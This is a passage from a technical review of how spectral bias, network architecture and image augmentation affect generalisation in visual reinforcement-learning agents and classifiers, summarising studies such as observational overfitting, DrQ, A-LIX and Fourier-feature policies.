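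### Irrelevant features that change with the level

The strongest evidence for implicit regularisation in policies comes from Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed observational overfitting in the game Sonic the Hedgehog, where they trained agents on 47 levels and tested them on 11 others. Maps of the pixels that influenced the agent highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen and background objects such as clouds, all of which change as the character advances. An agent that could see only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, still reached the target reward in training.

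Covering the scoreboard during training raised the mean reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for NatureCNN, a three-layer network, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a deeper one. IMPALA has residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Cobbe and colleagues had compared the same two networks on CoinRun.

Observational overfitting means relying on features of this kind, which correlate with progress in the training levels but have no effect on the game. To isolate it, Song and colleagues kept the rules of a task fixed and varied only what the agent saw. Each observation combined two functions of the true state $s$: $f(s)$, which was the same on every level, and $g_\theta(s)$, which differed for each level $\theta$.

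Their simplest case is the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the best action is a linear function of the state, $Ps$. The agent observes $W_c s$, which is the same on every level, and $W_\theta s$, which uses a random matrix for each level. Both matrices preserve lengths, so that $W^\top W$ is the identity and either part is enough to recover the state. On a single training level, every policy of the form

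$$\alpha\, P\,W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\, P\,W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps$$

is perfect, whatever the value of $\alpha$. On a new level, the second term uses the wrong matrix and gives a wrong contribution unless $\alpha = 1$.

In the one-step version of the problem, gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest policy matrix that fits. With one training level, this gives $\alpha = \frac{1}{2}$, so half of the action comes from the irrelevant features. With $n$ levels whose irrelevant features do not overlap, the share falls to $1/(n+1)$, or about 9% for ten levels. Song and colleagues proved that gradient descent from random initial weights also leaves some of the irrelevant component.

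In the full problem, with 100 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant inputs by default, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. It shrank when Song and colleagues replaced the policy matrix with a product of several matrices, or widened the layers of a two-layer version. A product of matrices can compute only what a single matrix can, so the extra layers helped by changing which solution gradient descent reached, an effect called implicit regularisation.

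This implicit regularisation is not spectral bias, however. All of these policies are linear functions of the observation, whether they overfit or not, so none of them oscillates as the observation changes. The policies that generalise differ from those that overfit in which inputs they use. At least one implicit regulariser in reinforcement learning therefore works without suppressing high frequencies in the learned function.

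### Larger networks that memorise less

Song and colleagues then built a version for convolutional networks. They turned the joint positions and velocities from simulated control tasks into 84 by 84 pixel images using randomly initialised deconvolutional networks, which enlarge a short list of numbers into a picture. Half of each image came from a network that was the same on every level, and the other half from one that changed with the level. They compared NatureCNN, IMPALA and IMPALA-LARGE, a deeper and wider version of IMPALA.

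On unseen levels, IMPALA-LARGE did best and NatureCNN worst, the same ranking as on CoinRun. The artificial images look nothing like a game, so the larger networks' advantage doesn't depend on being better suited to game graphics.

In a further test, the networks saw only the half of the image that changed with the level. No single rule then works for all levels, so a network can do well only by memorising how to act on each one. The table gives the results for the linear-quadratic regulator as the underlying task.

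| Network | Parameters | Levels memorised | Levels it failed to memorise |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 600,000 | 30 | 50 |
| IMPALA | 622,000 | 2 | 5 |
| IMPALA-LARGE | 823,000 | – | 2 |

IMPALA-LARGE, the network with the most parameters, memorised least. Difficulty in training alone does not explain this, because all three networks reached the maximum training reward on the ordinary version of the image tasks.

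Spectral bias could explain this. Memorising many levels may require a function whose output changes rapidly between images, and a network with a stronger spectral bias would learn such a function more slowly. But Song and colleagues did not measure the frequency of any policy, and the three networks differ in depth, width, pooling and residual connections. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, the wider networks had a weaker spectral bias. If the same holds for policies, the extra width of IMPALA-LARGE should have made memorising easier.

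Song and colleagues tried to predict the generalisation gap from the size of the weights, which limits how steeply a network's output can change. On the linear problem, most such measures grew far too quickly as they added layers, while the gap shrank. On CoinRun, the policy network's norms kept growing after training performance had levelled off. These measures are only loose upper limits on steepness, so their failure doesn't rule out a link between generalisation and the policy's actual smoothness.

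### Simple functions before training

*SimBa* measures frequency but does not use images or unseen levels. It measures complexity as the amplitude-weighted average frequency $C$ from *Neural Redshift*, and a network's simplicity score is the average of $1/C$ over 100 sets of random initial weights. The researchers computed the score on a grid of 90,000 points, each with only two input numbers. They computed it before training because the data keep changing during reinforcement learning, which makes trained networks hard to compare.

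The SimBa network standardises its observations and uses residual connections and layer normalisation. Adding either one of these last two to a fully connected network raised its simplicity score, and adding both raised it more. On difficult control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, residual connections increased the average return by 50 points, layer normalisation by 150, and the full design by 550. Among four architectures, those with higher simplicity scores also gained more from a larger critic.

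This is a correlation across a handful of designs, and the same components also make networks easier to train. Standardising the observations had a large effect by itself, since most other ways of normalising them did worse. The score also relies on the assumption that a network that starts simple ends up simple, a point on which Ramasinghe and colleagues disagree with Teney and colleagues.

Even if the score does predict a simple value function, the experiments don't test generalisation to new levels, because the researchers measured returns on the tasks the agents had trained on. Most of the agents also received body readings instead of images. The researchers describe convolutional versions as future work. Enlarging the critic generally helped, while enlarging the policy network tended to reduce returns, so the benefit seems to be mostly in value learning. Simpler functions may not always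 do better on new images either, since Teney and colleagues found supervised tasks on which more complex functions generalised better.

### Average pooling and translation

Trumpp and colleagues report results for convolutional agents on unseen levels. They got their idea from a programming mistake that shrank the layer after the convolutional encoder to a tiny fraction of its size without ruining the agent. In the standard IMPALA network, the encoder ends with 32 feature maps of 8 by 8 positions. The next layer receives all 2,048 values and holds 84% of the network's 626,256 parameters. Their network, Impoola, averages each map to a single value, so the next layer receives only 32 values.

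On the easy setting of Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the IMPALA network it was compared with, using 35% fewer parameters. To see why, Trumpp and colleagues moved the characters in the game Bigfish around the screen against a fixed background and recorded how much the action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed substantially with the IMPALA encoder and much less with Impoola. Taking the maximum of each feature map, or averaging it into a 2 by 2 grid, reduced this sensitivity less than Impoola's single average per map.

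A policy can be insensitive to translation without having low function frequency, and vice versa, as the two scores from the beginning of this reference illustrate. The brightness score $h$ varies rapidly, but it stays exactly the same when the picture shifts, as long as pixels that leave one edge return at the other. The checkerboard score $g$ varies slowly, but a shift of one pixel can reverse its sign.

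The two explanations overlap along one kind of path through the input space. If a policy's output doesn't depend on the position of a fish, it stays constant as the fish moves, so it has no high frequencies along that path. Impoola may or may not be smoother in other directions, such as when colours change or one screen blends into another. Measuring smoothness in those directions would help to separate the two explanations.

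The larger gains in games with a still view give some support to the translation explanation. In CoinRun and Ninja, the view follows the character, so a fixed position on the screen is always in the same place relative to the player. The ordinary encoder did better in these games, especially early in training, but it had no advantage in Caveflyer, where the view also follows the character. With harder levels and longer training, Impoola reached higher final scores in games with a moving view too. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that positions are useful at first, but that the network later overfits to them.

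Pooling also improved results that did not depend on generalisation. With 1,000 hard training levels, Impoola did better on the training levels themselves, and it also did better when agents could train on the full range of levels. Some of the gain must therefore come from easier learning. During training, the share of units in the second convolutional layer that produced almost no output grew in the IMPALA encoder but fell in Impoola. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly attributes the success of enlarged networks mainly to a small, well-structured connection between the encoder and the later layers, and reports that average pooling provides this more simply than earlier techniques.

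Invariance also matters for changes of appearance. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) derived bounds on the generalisation gap when the colours or background change but the task stays nearly the same. They concluded that the most important factor is how far the change moves the encoder's output. Their experiments on simulated robots with altered colours and backgrounds agreed with the theory.

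A smooth encoder keeps this distance small if the new image is close to the old one in pixel values. Replacing the whole background changes a large share of the pixels, so a smooth encoder may not keep the distance small. The encoder has to ignore the background specifically, which it could do even if its output changed rapidly with the robot's pose. Randomly shifting the training images can make the encoder similarly insensitive to position without changing the architecture.

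### Attacks on Atari policies

Some researchers have applied Fourier analysis to trained policies, but they analysed frequencies in images. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, studied deep Q-learning agents that play Atari games from screen images. For a given screen, Korkmaz computed a change that made the agent choose a different action without altering any pixel by more than 1/255 of the brightness range, then took the Fourier transform of that change.

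Korkmaz compared ordinary agents with agents that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist image changes designed to fool it. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the changes that fooled the adversarially trained agents had more of their energy at low image frequencies than those that fooled the ordinary agents. Korkmaz concluded that adversarially trained agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes.

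The shift in the spectrum does not by itself show that the policy has become more sensitive to low frequencies. For example, a linear score might have a weight of 1 on a low image frequency and 3 on a high one. The smallest change that alters the score by a given amount is proportional to the weights, so 10% of the change's energy is at the low frequency. If adversarial training reduces the high-frequency weight to 1, that share rises to 50%, even though the score's sensitivity to the low frequency has not changed.

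*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that policies trained to resist only high-frequency changes become more vulnerable to changes in another part of the frequency spectrum.

Reinforcement learning is probably not the cause of the shift. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that adversarial training also moves the successful attacks on image classifiers towards low image frequencies. Because adversarial training is a deliberate intervention, the shift gives no information about what ordinary gradient descent is biased towards. The Atari agents played the same games they had trained on, so these experiments did not measure a generalisation gap.

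Another of Korkmaz's results more closely resembles observational overfitting. Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and found that the ordinary RoadRunner agent was most sensitive to a part of the screen that its character can't reach. The adversarially trained agent was sensitive to a different pattern, concentrated in one column of pixels. Adversarial training had changed which irrelevant features affected the agent, but the agent still didn't rely only on relevant ones.

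### Depth, easier training and more levels

Deeper networks with residual connections often generalise better, but the experiments rarely change depth alone. Cobbe and colleagues found that IMPALA-LARGE beat IMPALA on CoinRun, but it had twice as many channels as well as five residual blocks instead of three. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* reports that making the IMPALA network two or four times as wide, without changing its depth, improved the speed of learning and the scores on unseen Procgen levels.

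Song and colleagues also trained larger image-classification networks on 100 CoinRun levels. Residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 out of 10 on unseen levels, so tripling the depth made no clear difference. AlexNet and two VGG networks, which have no residual connections, scored only 3.0. Inception-ResNet-v2 scored highest, at 6.5. Residual connections seem to matter more than depth here, but the networks differ in many other ways, and Inception-v4 scored 6.0 without them.

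Easier training explains some, but not all, improvements on unseen levels. An agent that has learned the game better will usually do better everywhere. But in the same CoinRun experiment, AlexNet and Inception-ResNet-v2 both scored a perfect 10 on the training levels, so the 3.5-point difference on unseen levels must come from how they solved the training levels.

Other improvements give the policy more information. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, gave their agents several successive frames, used convolutions over time as well as space, and increased the number of filters. These changes, together with a newer training algorithm, reduced the average gap to the best possible score from 0.58 to 0.36. A single frame often does not show which way an enemy is moving, and a smoother policy cannot supply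 that information.

The number and variety of training levels affect how well every architecture generalises. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that agents typically train on far fewer environments than a classifier has training examples. An agent may see millions of Procgen frames, but in the easy setting they all come from 200 levels. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) reports that in maze experiments with few training levels, an ordinary PPO agent did worse than a random policy. An agent that combined several policies avoided this and generally had a smaller generalisation gap.

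Training on more levels helps in a way that spectral bias does not. In the linear example, each additional level weakened the link between the irrelevant features and the right action, while the policy stayed equally smooth. But if a feature coincides with success on every training level, a low-frequency policy can follow it as easily as the intended feature. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so a policy can head for that end instead of the coin.

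## How does image augmentation interact with the bias?

Image augmentation can strengthen a convolutional network's preference for low image frequencies, weaken it, or teach the network to ignore something unrelated to frequency, such as colour. Agents that learn from images often fail without augmentation. This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because agents should have little need for augmentation if convolution and gradient descent already provided a strong enough bias.

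### Random shifts and larger encoders

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, trained soft actor-critic agents on three tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, using 84-by-84-pixel images instead of joint readings. They kept the policy network the same and tried convolutional encoders from five earlier agents, with 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. They found that agents with larger encoders did worse, and took this as a clear sign of overfitting. On a walking task, every encoder gave mediocre results.

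They then added random shifts. Each time they drew an image from the stored experience for training, they padded it by 4 pixels on every side, repeating the border pixels, and cut out a random 84 by 84 window, which moves the picture by up to 4 pixels in each direction. With shifts, all five encoders performed about equally well, and scores on the walking task rose considerably. The full method, DrQ, also averages the critic's targets and predictions over two shifted copies of each image. After 500,000 steps it scored 921 out of 1,000 on the walking task, compared with 964 for an agent that received joint readings.

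These agents were trained and tested on the same task, so the experiment did not measure a generalisation gap between levels. They overfitted to the limited experience they had gathered in a few hundred attempts at the task. Kostrikov and colleagues measured neither function frequency nor image frequency.

Shifts still help newer algorithms. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that they significantly improved learning for both soft actor-critic and the more recent DrM when the two used the same convolutional encoder.

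### What averaging over shifts removes

Random shifts act partly as a filter on image frequency. Suppose a model computes a linear score from a picture that contains a wave repeating every $P$ pixels from left to right. Averaging the score over the nine horizontal shifts from −4 to +4 pixels multiplies the wave's contribution by

$$G(P) = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{k=-4}^{4}\cos\frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

A wave with a period of 84 pixels, the width of the picture, keeps 98% of its effect. A wave with a period of 20 pixels keeps 70%, and one with a period of 4 pixels keeps 11%. DrQ also shifts images vertically, and the horizontal and vertical factors multiply, so the checkerboard score $g$ from the beginning of this reference shrinks to 1/81 of its size.

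Training also discourages the model from giving different scores to different shifts of the same image. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) analyses linear models with squared loss, for which training on augmented copies amounts to training on the average copy, plus a penalty equal to the variance of the score across copies. For a wave at a random position, this variance is proportional to $1 - G^2$, which is 0.037 for the 84-pixel wave and 0.988 for the 4-pixel one. If both waves are equally strong in the images, the penalty for using the shorter one is about 27 times as large. Random shifts therefore push a linear model towards low image frequencies.

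For a real network this is only an approximation. A nonlinear network's average output over nine sharp pictures generally differs from its output on their blurred average, so the network can learn to use fine texture wherever it appears. For example, a network could compare the picture with a sine wave and a cosine wave of period 4, square the two results and add them. The sum hardly changes when the picture shifts, but it depends entirely on the 4-pixel pattern. The calculation also ignores padding. It assumes that the whole wave moves, but a real shift cuts off up to four rows or columns and fills the gap with copies of the border.

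The filter also has no general effect on function frequency, because an augmentation smooths a function only in the directions in which it moves the images. Apart from border effects, shifts do not flatten the rapidly varying brightness score $h$, whereas randomly brightening and darkening the training images would.

In *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*, Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021) added a blur to the shifts in DrQ-v2, the successor to DrQ. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of the four nearest pixels, which removes a checkerboard completely and reduces a horizontal wave with a 4-pixel period to 71% of its amplitude. They report that this improved performance across the board, so losing some fine detail during training at least does no harm on these tasks.

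### Critics that fit their own predictions

The camera in the Control Suite keeps a fixed position relative to the robot, so a policy gains little from being insensitive to image shifts. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels*, Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) concluded that shifts must help in some other way. When they turned shifts off after 500,000 steps of a running task, the agent did slightly better than before. Agents trained without shifts from the start made no consistent progress.

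To find the cause, they collected 15,000 steps of random behaviour on the same task and trained only on those. They trained a critic until it converged, then trained a policy to maximise the critic's predictions. Image shifts made a difference only while the critic was learning. The table shows the resulting policies' scores. For comparison, the best attempt in the random data scored 10.8.

| How the critic learned | Policy's score |
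|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, with shifts | 86.5 |
| Convolutional encoder, no shifts | 9.2 |
| Joint readings, no encoder | 79.1 |
| Encoder frozen at random weights, no shifts | 43.6 |
| Encoder frozen after earlier training with shifts | 77.6 |
| No shifts, rescaled rewards | 38.6 |
| No shifts, targets with ten steps of real reward | 36.5 |

The critic trained without shifts had about a tenth of the training loss of the critic trained with them. Its predictions matched its own targets almost perfectly but corresponded less well to the rewards the agent later received. Early in training, the targets consist mostly of the critic's own arbitrary predictions, and this critic had fitted them. Cetin and colleagues call this catastrophic self-overfitting.

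They attribute it to a combination of three conditions: the agent learns only from temporal-difference errors, nothing regularises its convolutional encoder, and rewards are small and rare at first. The table supports the second and third, since freezing or removing the encoder helped, as did giving the rewards more weight. To test the first, they trained a convolutional network to copy an expert's actions from 500,000 recorded steps, and it matched the expert without augmentation. They suggest that a convolutional network's bias towards low frequencies is enough regularisation when the training signal is reliable.

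Without shifts, the encoder also became more sensitive to small changes in the image. Its features were 2.85 times as sensitive as those of the encoder trained with shifts, measured by their gradients with respect to the pixels. The published formula omits the square root that this measure normally includes, and if the calculation did too, the ratio was only about 1.7. Cetin and colleagues interpret the result as the encoder learning high-frequency information about its inputs, although sensitivity is not the same as function frequency.

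The network's feature maps also became rough, with values that jumped from one position to the next. Adding a checkerboard pattern to these maps raised the loss far more in the agent trained without shifts, so its critic had come to depend on such fine patterns.

Convolution alone was therefore not enough to make these agents learn smooth functions. The same kind of encoder worked well when trained to match an expert's actions, but badly when trained to match the critic's own early predictions. This agrees with Lyle and colleagues' finding that bootstrapped targets can work against a network's bias towards slowly varying functions.

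### Smoothing the encoder's gradients

Cetin and colleagues traced the rough feature maps to the gradients passed from the critic back to the encoder. They measured roughness at each position as the squared change in value to nearby positions, divided by the squared value at that position. Neighbouring values of 1 and 1.1 score about 0.01, while 1 and −1 score 4. Without shift augmentation, the gradients were much rougher, and the rough pattern persisted from one training batch to the next, so its effects accumulated.

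Random shifts can interrupt this accumulation. A convolutional encoder applies the same weights to every patch of the image, and a shift moves a patch to a different position in the feature map. Suppose the gradient is +1 at one position and −1 at the next. The same patch then sometimes receives +1 and sometimes −1, and the two roughly cancel over a batch. If the gradient is +1 at both positions, the contributions don't cancel.

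To produce this smoothing directly, they designed a layer called LIX, which replaces each value in a feature map with a randomly weighted average of its neighbours. In one dimension, a draw of 0.3 gives

$$\hat z_i = 0.7\,z_i + 0.3\,z_{i+1}$$

Gradients pass back through the same weights. If all positions share this draw, a gradient that alternates between +1 and −1 shrinks to 40% of its size, while a constant gradient is unchanged. The full method, A-LIX, adjusts the range of the random draws to keep gradient roughness near a set value. The range shrinks as the critic's targets become more informative.

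A-LIX used no image augmentation. On 12 control tasks of medium difficulty, its average final score was 720, compared with 671 for DrQ-v2, although each method won on six tasks. On three humanoid tasks, A-LIX averaged 592 and DrQ-v2 averaged 478. On Atari 100k, which allows about two hours of play per game, A-LIX reached a mean score of 0.753, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The best earlier method in the comparison, which used augmentation and an additional prediction task, had a mean of 0.704 but a slightly higher median than A-LIX.

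Cetin and colleagues ran two further experiments that help to identify what kind of smoothness matters. In one, they limited how steeply the output of the encoder's last convolutional layer could change. This helped in some cases, but worked less well than random shifts. In the other, they blurred the gradients with an adjustable Gaussian filter. This also worked less well than shifts, and they think the filter destroyed useful information. Limiting steepness is closer than blurring to restraining function frequency, so its weaker performance relative to shifts suggests that shifts help mainly by making the features consistent across neighbouring positions.

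### A different explanation for the same benefit

In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) attribute the benefit of augmentation to plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning from new data. They tracked the share of active units in each part of a DrQ-v2 agent. With augmentation, the critic's share recovered almost to the level of an untrained network. The shares in the encoder and policy changed in similar ways with or without augmentation. Periodically resetting the last layers helped greatly without augmentation but made little difference with it.

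They also gave the agent a frozen encoder that had been trained on ImageNet, and augmentation still improved learning by a wide margin. A frozen encoder doesn't learn from gradients, so smoother encoder gradients can't easily explain this improvement, and shifts probably help in more than one way. Cetin and colleagues' frozen encoder worked without shifts, but it had already learned the same task, which may explain the different result.

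The two groups agree that augmentation matters most early in training. Ma and colleagues found that agents could do without it once the critic had recovered, but that turning it on late did not rescue an agent that had started without it. An explanation based only on the smoothness of the final policy would not predict this dependence on timing.

### Gaining robustness at one image frequency and losing it at another

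Experiments on classifiers show more directly how augmentation affects which image frequencies a network uses. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* compares convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and tested on corrupted images. Shot noise is random speckle, which has relatively more high-frequency content than photographs do. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. The table gives the networks' test accuracies.

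| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Low contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Adding Gaussian noise to the training images raised accuracy on images with shot noise by about 25 points and lowered accuracy on low-contrast images by the same amount. When the researchers added single waves to the test images, the network trained with noise was much more robust to high-frequency waves than the ordinary network, but slightly less robust to the lowest-frequency ones. They conclude that this augmentation makes a network rely more on low image frequencies.

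Lin and colleagues' formula gives the same result for a linear model. Gaussian noise has equal variance at every image frequency, so its penalty is the same as ordinary weight decay. As in Godfrey and colleagues' analysis, this penalty mostly removes frequencies that are weak in the training images. In photographs these are the high frequencies, so noise strengthens the preference for low frequencies that the photographs' spectrum already creates.

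Adding low-frequency noise to images can make a network less accurate on fog, even when the noise has the same average spectrum as fog. When the researchers added such noise, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74% to 46%, although the network became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because photographs carry most of their information at low frequencies.

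More varied augmentation avoids much of the trade-off. AutoAugment improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions, even after the researchers removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the test fair. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) reports that adding waves of many frequencies during training made a classifier less vulnerable across the frequency spectrum.

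### Erasing parts of the spectrum

*Spectrum Random Masking for Generalization in Image-based Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2022) applied this idea to agents. The method takes the Fourier transform of an observation, sets a randomly chosen ring of frequencies to zero, and converts the result back into an image. It keeps the recorded action and reward the same. It alters half of the training batches and no test images.

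They trained agents with convolutional encoders on five control tasks and tested them with colours and video backgrounds the agents had never seen. Their baselines included DrQ and SVEA. SVEA trains the critic on both original and augmented images but computes the critic's targets only from the originals, to avoid the instability that strong augmentation can cause. The version of SVEA in the table blends training images with unrelated pictures. Scores are averages out of 1,000.

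| Agent | Colours, easy | Colours, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 876 | 603 | 578 | 139 |
| DrQ with masking | 935 | 833 | 754 | 227 |
| SVEA | 929 | 889 | 848 | 468 |
| SVEA with masking | 942 | 911 | 896 | 581 |

Masking improved both agents in every condition. But DrQ with masking still did badly on the hard videos, where blending in unrelated pictures helped more. Random shifts had been almost enough to solve the original versions of some of these tasks, but they helped little when the background moved.

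For a linear model, masking counteracts the preference for strong frequencies. Suppose a low image frequency with variance 1 and a high one with variance 0.01 each predict the target perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero takes 99% of the prediction from the low frequency. If training masks each frequency independently at random, the penalty that Lin and colleagues derived depends only on how much each contributes to the prediction, and it is smallest when each contributes half. Huang and colleagues masked whole rings of frequencies and used nonlinear networks, so this is only a rough guide to why their method worked.

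They also tried erasing a fixed band of image frequencies. Early in training, removing low frequencies slowed learning, while removing high ones made little difference. Later, agents that kept the high frequencies did better than those that kept the low ones. The paper cites the frequency principle in support, but that principle concerns function frequency, which the experiment did not measure. In most conditions, erasing random bands worked better than erasing any fixed one.

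*XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) alters the strength of image frequencies in simulated driving scenes. It makes smaller changes in the regions that matter most to the policy, where changes would do more damage. The augmentation starts only after the agent has learned to drive reasonably well, because strong changes early on could destabilise exploration.

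### Reinforcement, replacement and unrelated invariances

Augmentation that makes high image frequencies less reliable or less useful, as Gaussian noise does, reinforces a preference for low ones. Whether this helps depends on the test conditions, since it protects against speckle but worsens performance in fog.

Augmentation replaces the bias when training alone no longer restrains the function. In the critic networks of Cetin and colleagues, shifts or A-LIX supplied a smoothness that the encoder did not maintain by itself. Robots that learn by imitation provide a clearer example for function frequency, although the inputs were sets of points rather than images. *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* (2026) weakens spectral bias by encoding the positions of points in a 3D scan as waves, some of them very short. Short waves can cause overfitting,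 so the method adds random noise to the points during training, which teaches the network to ignore frequencies that carry no useful information. The data, rather than a fixed bias built into the network, then determine which high frequencies remain.

Other augmentations teach an invariance that has little to do with either kind of frequency. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that random convolution, which changes an image's colours, works better for unseen colours, while blending in other pictures works better for unseen video backgrounds. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) distinguish changes that preserve the value of each action, which help an agent learn from less experience, from changes that imitate the variety of new environments,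 which narrow the generalisation gap.

Training a policy to be invariant to the wrong transformation does harm, however smooth the resulting policy is. Mirroring an image doesn't change how much fine and coarse detail it contains, and in most image classification it doesn't change the label either. But when an agent has to swing up a pole by pushing a cart left or right, the correct push for the mirrored image is in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues found that random flips and rotations could make their agents worse, because the recorded actions and rewards no longer matched what the images showed.

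## When does a preference for low frequencies produce the wrong behaviour?

A preference for low-frequency functions can produce the wrong behaviour in two ways. The right function may vary too rapidly for the network to learn in the time available, or a simpler wrong function may fit the training data just as well. Training loss stays high in the first case and can fall to zero in the second, so it helps to tell them apart. Longer training, or a network that learns high frequencies faster, can fix underfitting, but neither helps to identify which of two perfectly fitting functions is right. How often either failure occurs depends on the task, and Teney and colleagues found several tasks for which the usual preference for simple functions is inadequate.

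### Robots that have to react to small differences

Yang and colleagues' critics underfitted because their targets varied too rapidly, and policies can underfit for the same reason. A robot holding a peg over a hole should push the peg in if it is lined up but reposition it if it is slightly off, even though the two scenes look almost identical. *Fourier Features Let Agents Learn High Precision Policies with Imitation Learning* tests whether spectral bias keeps robots from learning such distinctions when their policies are trained to copy recorded demonstrations, without rewards.

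The main input is a point cloud, a list of positions in three-dimensional space calculated from depth-camera images. Most point-cloud encoders process the coordinates with small fully connected networks, so the study provides evidence about function frequency but little about convolution. The researchers replaced each coordinate with Fourier features, which are sine and cosine waves with 16 wavelengths between 4 metres and 2 centimetres. Two points 5 millimetres apart have almost the same coordinates in a space 4 metres wide, but they are a quarter of a cycle apart on the shortest wave, so the sine can change from 0 to 1 between them.

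The table gives average results for one type of encoder. The simulated results are success rates, and the real-robot results are average scores as a share of the maximum.

| Tasks | Input | Ordinary coordinates | Fourier features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 simulated kitchen tasks | Point clouds | 13.2% | 33.9% |
| 4 simulated tabletop tasks | Point clouds | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| 4 tasks on a real robot | Point clouds and colour images | 14.8% | 40.2% |

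Success at closing a drawer, one of the kitchen tasks, rose from 34% to 72%. Other encoders also improved on the kitchen tasks, but some gained almost nothing on the tabletop ones. The real-robot tests, which included stacking cups and folding, had only 16 attempts per task, and the operators knew which policy they were running.

Difficulty with fine detail explains only part of the gain from Fourier features. When the researchers thinned the point clouds to about 2,000 points, the gain shrank considerably, as expected if the features help the network use detail. They also trained and tested a policy with random noise of about 5 centimetres on every point, which hides nearly all the fine geometry. With Fourier features, this policy still succeeded 24% of the time in the kitchen, compared with 13% for the policy that used ordinary coordinates without the noise. About half the gain therefore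 remained when little detail was available. The researchers suggest that Fourier features may also make learning easier more generally.

The method normally adds much less noise during training, and removing it made little difference. On eight of the kitchen tasks, policies with Fourier features succeeded 41.4% of the time with this noise and 39.9% without it.

The paper says that convolutional networks are more inclined towards high frequencies, but the studies it cites are about image frequency. One of its own comparisons is more relevant. The researchers arranged the same kind of 3D positions in a grid, like the pixels of an image, and gave them to a convolutional network. Without Fourier features, this network succeeded on 39.5% of attempts in the kitchen, more than any encoder that used point clouds alone, although a caption describes it as struggling. The result fits the theory that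 convolutional networks are relatively quick to learn functions of a few neighbouring pixels that vary rapidly, but the networks also differed in other ways.

### Shortcuts at high and low image frequencies

The second failure is common in image classification, where a network can learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the training labels but isn't one people want the network to use. Two studies looked for shortcuts among image frequencies, but neither measured function frequency.

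In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) first trained a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on each of four sets of artificial images. Each set had four classes, one of which contained image frequencies from only a quarter of the spectrum, with a different quarter for each set. The network learned this class first every time, even when it contained only the highest frequencies. Which image frequencies a classifier learns first therefore depends on how well they separate the classes.

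They then trained the network on photographs from ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one image frequency at a time, recorded how much the loss rose, and identified the 5% of frequencies that mattered most. Finally, they reduced all the test images to those frequencies. With only the zebra frequencies left, the network recognised 80% of the zebras, but it also labelled 12% of the other images as zebras. With only the container-ship frequencies, it recognised 54% of the ships and mislabelled 19% of the other images. For six of the ten classes, the network recognised at most 14% of the images after the same procedure.

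To find out how such shortcuts affect generalisation, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues collected drawings, sculptures, toys and other depictions of related things. They used horses in place of zebras, and the network gave the expected answer, "zebra", for only 3% of the horses, compared with an average of 37% over the ten classes. They conclude that the network had learned the stripes and largely ignored the animal's shape. This is a harsh test, since people also use stripes to tell zebras from horses. A shortcut can also make a network look better than it is. The network gave the expected answer for 43% of fishing vessels, which have textures similar to those of container ships.

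*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, published in June 2026, found shortcuts at the low-frequency end of the spectrum. It covers images in which texture matters more than shape, such as pictures of fabrics, ground surfaces and tissue under a microscope. The researchers removed more and more of the lowest frequencies from both the training and test images, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch at each step.

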